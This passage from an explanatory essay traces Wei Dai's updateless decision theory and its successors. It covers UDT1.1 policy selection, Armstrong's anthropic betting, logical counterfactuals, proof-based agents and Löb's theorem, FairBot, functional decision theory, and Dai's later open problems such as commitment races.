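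Under UDT1, the 2009 version, each copy chooses only for the input it has received, so copy 1 has to ask what its choosing A would imply about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and they get nothing either way. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A. Both options then seem to be worth $10, so copy 1 may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

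UDT1.1 puts its input aside and compares complete policies first. Here there are four.

| Copy 1 picks | Copy 2 picks | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The two best policies tie, and the program breaks the tie by a fixed rule, such as taking the first on its list. Both copies run the same search with the same rule, so they choose the same policy. Each copy then looks up its own number, and one picks A while the other picks B.

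McAllister sets out the two versions formally in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. In UDT1.1, the "mathematical intuition" assigns probabilities to execution histories for each complete mapping from inputs to outputs, not for each single output. The agent can find the best mapping before it receives any input and then look up its outputs. But the number of mappings grows quickly. With two possible outputs and 20 possible inputs, there are already more than a million.

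McAllister did not accept that UDT1 must fail Dai's test. Under UDT1, both copies choose correctly if copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will pick B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 is equally certain that copy 1 will pick A. Nesov called this cheating, since one can make an agent do anything by choosing the right mathematical intuition for it. McAllister answered with general conditions that did not mention the desired result. The agent had to be certain what would follow from each output, and correct about both the payoff of the output it gave and what would have happened if it had given the other one. In Dai's problem, only intuitions that lead the copies to win meet all these conditions. Nesov replied that an agent with no way to infer which winning arrangement will occur should not be certain of either.

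In a later problem that removes the tie, an experimenter tells each of two people which of two buttons to press, and the buttons may be the same or different. Each person gets $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. A UDT1 agent that relies on proofs and hears "press button 1" can't prove what it will earn by obeying, because that also depends on how its counterpart responds to a different message. A UDT1.1 agent evaluates both responses together and finds that obeying is best. One contributor objected that a UDT1 agent using probabilities would obey too, unless it thought that its own obedience made the other's less likely.

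UDT1 can therefore succeed if its intuition, which Dai left unspecified, happens to link the copies' choices correctly. UDT1.1 doesn't need such a link in these cases. Dai thought the fix was straightforward only for agents with the same code and preferences. Agents with different aims raise harder problems.

### What Beauty should pay

Under UDT, an agent with copies doesn't have to say who it probably is, but it does have to say how much it cares about each person it might be. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, shows how much these preferences affect the agent's decisions. His anthropic decision theory, which he describes as the anthropic version of UDT, uses only the agent's preferences and the ordinary probabilities of the coin toss.

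Each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The most she should pay depends on whether she cares about the total her awakenings earn or the average per awakening. If she cares about the total, buying at £x loses £x on heads and gains £2(1 − x) on tails. The policy's expected value is £(1 − 1.5x), so she should pay up to £2/3, as a thirder would. If she cares about the average, the gain on tails is only £(1 − x). The expected value is then £(0.5 − x), so she should pay up to £0.50, as a halfer would.

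Selfishness is harder to define. Armstrong uses a variant in which two possible people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, are identical except for their names. An experimenter creates one of them at random if a coin lands heads, and both if it lands tails. Sleeping Beauty might care only about her own body, so a heads world containing only Snow White is worth nothing to her. Or she might identify with whoever has her mind, and so care about Snow White when only Snow White exists, but not when both do.

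| What she cares about | Value of buying at £x | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Total for all copies | ½(−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) | £2/3 |
| Average over copies | ½(−x) + ½(1 − x) | £1/2 |
| Her own body | ¼(−x) + ½(1 − x) | £2/3 |
| Whoever has her mind on heads, herself on tails | ½(−x) + ½(1 − x) | £1/2 |

The two selfish results also depend on the principle that situations with the same possible joint decisions and the same payoffs call for the same choice. Armstrong admits that a causal decision theorist could reject this principle.

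Dai wanted to do without the reference class that anthropic reasoning needs, but a similar problem returns when Beauty cares about average welfare, because she has to decide whom to include in the average. If she includes only her copies, she pays up to £0.50 for the coupon. If she also includes ten bystanders, who gain nothing from it, she pays up to about £0.65, and this limit approaches £2/3 as the number of bystanders grows. Armstrong points out that deciding whom to include parallels choosing a reference class. The decision is just as arbitrary, though it may be easier to accept that people differ in whom they care about than that they disagree about what the evidence shows.

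### Values that contain the word "me"

A more serious problem is that UDT cannot represent indexical values, a common kind of preference that depends on who has it. If two copies of you each want the only chocolate bar for "me", they want different things, even though they would describe their wishes in the same words. UDT's utility function is fixed before the agent learns who it is. Dai has pointed out that this function need not value all copies equally and could, for example, favour copy 1 from the start. But copy 2 would then also work for copy 1's benefit, even after learning its own number.

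In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai considered three ways to build a selfish agent. It could value its own perceptions. It could have a fixed utility function that describes the agent in enough detail to pick it out. Or it could begin by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who did not make it. Agents of the first and third kinds refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, so they are not reflectively consistent. The second kind is consistent, but people are not born with such descriptions in their brains. Dai still thought it plausible that humans have selfish values, and has called what to do about this a big open problem. He does not think people with selfish values can just use CDT, because anyone able to rewrite themselves would have reason to give up both CDT and their indexical values.

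### A defence of updating

If indexical values are legitimate, updating may not have been a mistake. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni 2024) defends an agent that updates on its place in the world and also treats its choice as evidence about what its copies do. An agent with this combination says yes in the green room.

Such an agent can accept bets that together guarantee a loss. On Sunday, someone offers Beauty a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, and she takes it. At each awakening, he offers her another bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. If she now assigns heads a probability of 1/3 and counts the winnings from both tails awakenings, she values this bet at −$19/3 + (2/3) × $12, or about $1.67, and accepts. She then loses $2 overall whether the coin lands heads ($17 − $19) or tails (−$14 + $12).

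DiGiovanni answers that if Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, she will commit to refusing the second bet and lose nothing by being an updater. If she can't, then when she wakes she no longer has the point of view she had on Sunday and has no reason to choose by it. He also thinks it would be strange for beliefs about the world to depend on one's decision theory or on how selfish one is. In his view, people should first decide what to believe on epistemic grounds, and then decide what to do.

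He adds that refusing to update can also go wrong. Suppose God tosses a coin and puts a red jacket on one of ten people, chosen at random, if it lands heads, or on all ten if it lands tails. Everyone in red may accept a deal that pays $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails. You see that your jacket is red, keep your probability of heads at 1/2, and care only about your own money, so you accept. But before the toss, the expected value of accepting was 0.05 × $5 − 0.5 × $1, or −$0.25. This problem arises for an agent that doesn't update and then evaluates a single act. A UDT agent that cared about the ten people equally, or about one of them fixed in advance, would evaluate the policy of accepting whenever the jacket is red, and would refuse.

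In the comments, one critic compared updating and EDT to two recipes for purple paint, one that adds the red before the blue and one that adds it after. Either recipe works, but someone who follows both adds too much red. DiGiovanni rejected the comparison because updating is a theory of belief and EDT is a theory of choice.

Dai replied that many agents able to change themselves would become updateless and drop their indexical values, and that their descendants would inherit the change. Almost every agent in the universe would then have stopped updating, which seemed odd to Dai if updating is correct. DiGiovanni did not find it odd, because those agents had been bound by their predecessors and he had not. He added that an agent that binds itself today can still use everything it learned before today.

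Dai then asked why today should be the cut-off. Suppose you someday decide that being updateless is right and adopt your current probabilities as your prior. You might then reflect that you would have made the same resolution at fifteen if you had known about the idea, and act as if you had. Dai added that people do not run a decision theory with a definite algorithm and utility function. They act on ideas, including philosophical ones, and he did not know which prior they would eventually conclude, through philosophy, that they should use. DiGiovanni agreed that people work this way but saw no conflict with his own view. He also could see no mistake, from his present point of view, that acting on a resolution he might have made at fifteen would correct.

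## The coin toss decided by mathematics, and MIRI's research

It is harder to decide how far back an agent should go for its prior when the knowledge it lacked was mathematical. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, a LessWrong post of September 2009, Nesov replaced the coin in his puzzle with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. An even digit counts as tails and an odd one as heads. The digit is 8, so Omega asks you for the $100.

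Before you work out the digit, odd and even seem equally likely, so paying is the better policy, as it was with the coin. But unlike the coin toss, the 10,000th digit of pi could not have turned out differently: it had to be even. The fixed weights in Dai's algorithm don't help, because they apply to possible worlds, and a good mathematical intuition subroutine will report that the digit is even. An agent that has computed the digit can pay only by choosing as if it didn't yet know the answer. Choosing this way is known as logical updatelessness.

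### What Omega predicts

Whether there is any reason to pay depends on how Omega makes its prediction. Suppose your rule is to pay only if you calculate that the digit is odd, and Omega predicts you by running your program unchanged. If the digit is even, Omega asks for money and you refuse. If it is odd, the simulated you calculates this and pays, so you collect $10,000. You get the best outcome in both cases without ignoring a calculation.

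Nesov's Omega blocks this by editing the program before running it. His example uses the 10,001st digit, which is 5. Your program contains the line "if the digit is odd, pay". Omega replaces the test with "false", runs the edited program, sees no payment and keeps the $10,000.

Dai asked whether Nesov would still pay if the puzzle used 0 in place of a digit of pi, and how Omega could compute what you would do if 0 were odd. He argued that such questions have no objective answer, because the result depends on Omega's code. An agent that knew this code could rewrite itself to get the prize, so if such problems count, no decision algorithm is reflectively consistent. Nesov thought the two cases differed only in degree. Knowledge of a remote digit enters a program at one point, where Omega can change it, while the knowledge that 1 is odd affects almost everything the program does.

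Dai later saw how an agent could pay without supposing that arithmetic might have been different. Suppose Omega makes its predictions by editing copies of you. When your calculation returns "even", you might be the real agent and the digit is even, or you might be an edited copy in Omega's prediction and the digit is odd. Since you can't tell which, you should act as if you don't know the digit. This makes the puzzle much like Newcomb's problem, but the argument works only if Omega edits code.

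### Whose ignorance?

Another argument for paying doesn't depend on how Omega works. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, an AI that can't compute the millionth digit of pi has to write a program to face Omega in its place. The program will have all the computing power it needs. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay, which amounts to a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI will therefore write a program that pays, even though the digit will be as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4. If the AI is going to become more powerful itself, it has the same reason to make its future self pay. Reflective consistency thus seems to require a "logical prior" that never changes.

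Participants at a MIRI workshop in September 2013 tried to construct a logical prior. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* suggests that an agent should inherit its prior from its creators, who lacked the power to calculate the digits in question. But that prior would be partly an accident, since programmers with a faster computer would know more digits and pass on a different one. The agent could instead use a prior from before anyone had calculated anything, but it would then have very little to reason with.

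The prior must also let the agent calculate when calculation is useful. If someone offers a plain bet on the digit, the agent should work out the digit first. The participants' first two attempts failed. One built up a theory statement by statement, checking only for short contradictions, and could reach a point where adding either a statement or its negation produced such a contradiction. The other scored theories by how many consistency checks they passed, but it implied both that arithmetic is consistent and that arithmetic is inconsistent.

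The third attempt drew random proofs from a mixture of theories, including one in which the billionth digit is even and one in which it is odd, and gave short proofs more weight. With this change alone, the agent would still bet without calculating. The participants therefore borrowed an idea from Dai and had the agent choose which program to run next instead of which answer to give. Suppose the agent wins $100 for naming the digit's parity correctly. Saying "even" is worth $50 on average if the two theories have equal weight. Running a program that computes the digit and reports its parity is worth $100, because each theory implies that the program will be right. The notes call this version UDT1.5 and conclude that it handles both the bet and the mugging "given a suitable prior", which leaves open which prior is suitable.

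### An agent that searches for proofs

By then, people working on UDT had been meeting through the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was called until 2013, for several years. The institute had a mailing list on decision theory, and Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* began as an email to a list called decision-theory-workshop. Slepnev wrote that his algorithm built on Nesov's idea of "ambient control", which built on UDT, which built on TDT.

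Nesov explained the connection in a September 2010 post, *Controlling Constant Programs*. UDT was the first scheme in which an agent works out for itself where its decision has effects. Slepnev's agent does this with formal proofs instead of Dai's "mathematical intuition". Here is his version of Newcomb's problem, in which 1 means taking one box and 2 means taking both.

```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
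    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The agent can read the code of `world()` and its own code. It goes through every proof up to a fixed length and notes each theorem of the form "agent() == a implies world() == u". It then finds the theorem with the largest u and returns the corresponding a.

Two such theorems have short proofs. Replacing `agent()` with 1 gives $1,000,000, and replacing it with 2 gives $1,000. The agent therefore returns 1 and gets the million. If the prediction came from a different program, `agent2()`, the agent would first have to prove that `agent2()` always returns the same value as `agent()`. That proof would establish the link between choice and prediction that Dai's algorithm needs.

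Since the agent returns 1, the statement "agent() == 2" is false. In logic a false statement implies anything, so "agent() == 2 implies world() == 1000000000" is also true. The agent can't prove this and take both boxes, as long as arithmetic is consistent and the search is long enough to find the contradiction that would follow. If the agent did prove it, it could combine this theorem with the $1,000 one to prove that it will not return 2. It could then prove that returning 2 leads to any payoff at all, so it would return 2, contradicting what it had just proved. The agent therefore never proves which option is impossible, so it can compare them all.

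### The five-and-ten problem

A less thorough search can lead an agent to choose badly even when the choice is trivial. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It first looks for a proof of the following statement and takes the $5 if it finds one.

X: If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that such a proof exists. Under the theorem, any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic and proves "if X is provable, then X is true" also proves X. Here, if X is provable, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. That makes the first half of X true, and the second half is true because the agent doesn't take the $10. The system can derive this implication from the agent's code, so it proves X. The agent therefore takes the $5 without having proved anything false.

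Slepnev's agent avoids the trap if its search is long enough, because it also finds the proof that taking the $10 yields $10. The discussion of Nesov's post contains another remedy, the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't take some action immediately takes it. Since the $10 bill is worth $10, X can be true only if the agent doesn't take that bill. A proof of X would therefore yield a proof that the agent leaves the $10, and the rule would then make the agent take it. That can't happen in a consistent system, so X has no proof.

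Replacing proofs with probabilities brings the trouble back. One of Slepnev's commenters imagined a world where action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. The agent is 99% confident that if it takes action 1 it gets 1, and that if it takes action 2 it gets 5, so it takes action 2 and gets 5. Both "if" statements are then true, the first because the agent doesn't take action 1. This is a serious difficulty for Dai's original design, because a mathematical intuition that gives high probability only to true statements can still lead the agent to a bad choice.

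### Cooperation by proof

Löb's theorem also underlies one of MIRI's best-known results. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2014) studied programs that read each other's source code and then play the game once. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Let X be the statement that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. If X is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so X is true. By Löb's theorem X is therefore provable, and the copies cooperate. The result also holds for two FairBots written in different programming languages, whereas an older program that cooperated only with exact copies of itself would defect.

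FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, though it could safely defect. PrudentBot does better because it cooperates only if it can also prove, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

The paper's debt to UDT is indirect. Barasz and colleagues do not mention UDT, but they credit the FairBot result to an unpublished draft by Slepnev, name Drescher's book among their inspirations, and thank Dai and Nesov for comments. Their agents decide by proving facts about programs, as in the proof-based versions of UDT, but have no prior to preserve and no observations to update on. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still uses FairBot to show how two programs can reach a stable agreement to cooperate.

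In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) took much more from Dai. They credit UDT with the ideas of choosing a policy before updating and of evaluating that policy by supposing that the agent's algorithm has a different output. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had each found the second idea independently. The paper includes a proof-based version of UDT that goes through outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy it can prove leads to the outcome being considered.

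This algorithm works when it evaluates its own choices, but not always when it evaluates another program's. Suppose a program always outputs "Low", although "High" would be best and "Medium" second best. The algorithm can prove that the program never outputs "Medium", and hence that outputting "Medium" would lead to the best outcome, so it may recommend "Medium". Soares and Fallenstein asked whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts as an agent. They doubted that logical implication was the right way to define what would have happened.

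In 2016 MIRI researchers made progress on the other gap in Dai's proposal with logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or refuting them. If late digits of pi are hard to predict, a logical inductor learns to give each one about a 10% chance of being 7. But logical induction is a theory of belief, and it doesn't specify when an agent should stop using its latest beliefs. Logical inductors learn to trust their future beliefs over their current ones, while an agent that pays in Nesov's puzzle has to act on earlier beliefs that it has since revised.

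### Functional decision theory

MIRI's fullest statement of its own theory came in 2017. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, list Dai's post among several works with similar ideas, and Dai has called FDT their variant of UDT. The paper's equations make the relation easier to see. With V for utility, P for the agent's probabilities and x for what it has observed, a CDT agent picks the act a that maximises

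E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

and an FDT agent picks the a that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

where "do" means setting a variable and recalculating everything that depends on it, and G is a graph of what depends on what. The CDT agent sets its physical act. The FDT agent sets the output of its decision procedure, as in TDT. In the CDT formula, x is also a fact that the agent takes as given. In the FDT formula it only identifies which output the agent is choosing, as the input does in UDT. FDT therefore keeps TDT's diagrams but drops its updating. In the ordinary counterfactual mugging, an FDT agent pays if P is its distribution from before the toss.

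One of the paper's examples shows when an FDT agent refuses to pay blackmail, the policy that Schwarz criticised. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, at a cost to you of $1,000,000, unless you pay $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that you will pay. If she wrongly expects payment from a fraction e of people who would refuse, refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average, while paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent refuses whenever e is below 0.1%, even after it receives the blackmail letter and knows that she has made a mistake.

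The paper uses single acts for simplicity, but Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses whole policies, as UDT1.1 does. They also leave open how to construct G, which they call "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. The graph has to show which predictions depend on the agent's output, a task Dai had given to mathematical intuition. P can also include arithmetic. In their example, a variable for 6288 + 1048 has most of its probability on 7336. But the equation doesn't specify how much arithmetic the agent may do before fixing P, so it doesn't determine whether an agent that knows the digit of pi should pay.

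*Embedded Agency* (2019), another MIRI work, makes that question look even harder. It contrasts Alexei, who acts on his universe from outside, with Emmy, who is part of hers, just as Dai's agent is part of the world program. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't hold even one complete hypothesis about it, yet UDT's agent has to start with a list of them.

### Dai's second thoughts

By September 2023 Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory and no longer knew whether UDT was on the right track. He suggested that MIRI might have interested more academic philosophers if it had presented this line of work as evidence that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised, instead of presenting FDT as a clear advance. He soon decided this was unfair to MIRI, since he hadn't objected when its researchers sent him drafts. Early on, UDT had seemed to solve several problems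 at once, and nobody knew that the remaining ones would stay open for so long.

He listed seven open problems, including indexical values, anthropic reasoning and the definition of logical counterfactuals. He also asked how people, who can't read their own source code, are supposed to judge whether their decisions are linked to anyone else's.

Another item on the list concerns a mixed population. Suppose 90% of agents follow UDT and 10% follow CDT, and that they meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma once. Nobody can tell who follows which theory. A player gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The UDT agents know that they all choose alike. If they defect, they get 1 each. If they cooperate, they average

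0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7

so they cooperate. The CDT agents defect and average

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6

A CDT agent in this population has no reason to adopt UDT, and CDT wins by Yudkowsky's test of whose followers end up richer. The result depends on the agents being anonymous. If the UDT agents could recognise CDT agents and defect against them, they would average 2.8 and the CDT agents would get 1.

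One commenter thought this had more to do with numbers than with decision theory, because when two groups each choose the policy that is best for the group, the smaller one can exploit the larger. Dai answered that the case isn't symmetrical. If UDT agents are the 10%, the CDT majority still defects, the UDT agents defect too, and everyone gets 1. I think the example does little to show that a UDT agent chooses badly, because the agent's alternative is a payoff of 1, not 4.6.

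 It does weaken the claim that any rational agent would want to convert.

### Commitment races

Being a good predictor can also be a disadvantage. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human knows that the agent can simulate them perfectly, so they write 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

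The agent could protect itself by settling on 5 before it works out what the human will do. A human who expects this can do no better than to write 5 too. But the human can also commit early, and if both players settle on 9 without considering each other, both get nothing. In this commitment race, each player gains by committing before the other, but the earlier they commit, the less they know about what they are committing to.

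Dai worried that such races extend into "logical time", the order in which agents work things out, regardless of clock time. Logical updatelessness makes this worse, because an agent that chooses from an earlier state of mathematical ignorance in effect commits earlier, before working out what others will do. Going back further makes the agent harder to exploit but also more likely to lock itself into a disastrous conflict. One researcher replied to Dai that he and Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, had spent several months building logically updateless agents out of logical inductors. They had also run into commitment races, as well as the problem of defining counterfactuals.

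Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents called infra-Bayesianism, was more optimistic. Kosoy thought that none of the old formalisations of UDT was correct, but that later theory supported the intuition behind it and many of its recommendations. Kosoy described agents that begin by demanding their best possible payoff and gradually lower their demands until some group of them can guarantee what its members want. Two sufficiently similar agents of this kind end up cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, but very different ones may both defect. Kosoy at first claimed that such agents always reach efficient outcomes, but withdrew the claim while working through Dai's questions.

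Dai still considered most of the problems wide open. In his experience, an approach that seems close to solving a philosophical problem usually reveals new ones. He and Kosoy also disagreed about where an agent's prior should come from. Kosoy thinks the choice is partly subjective, since no prior does best in every universe. Dai said he would find such an answer unsatisfying.
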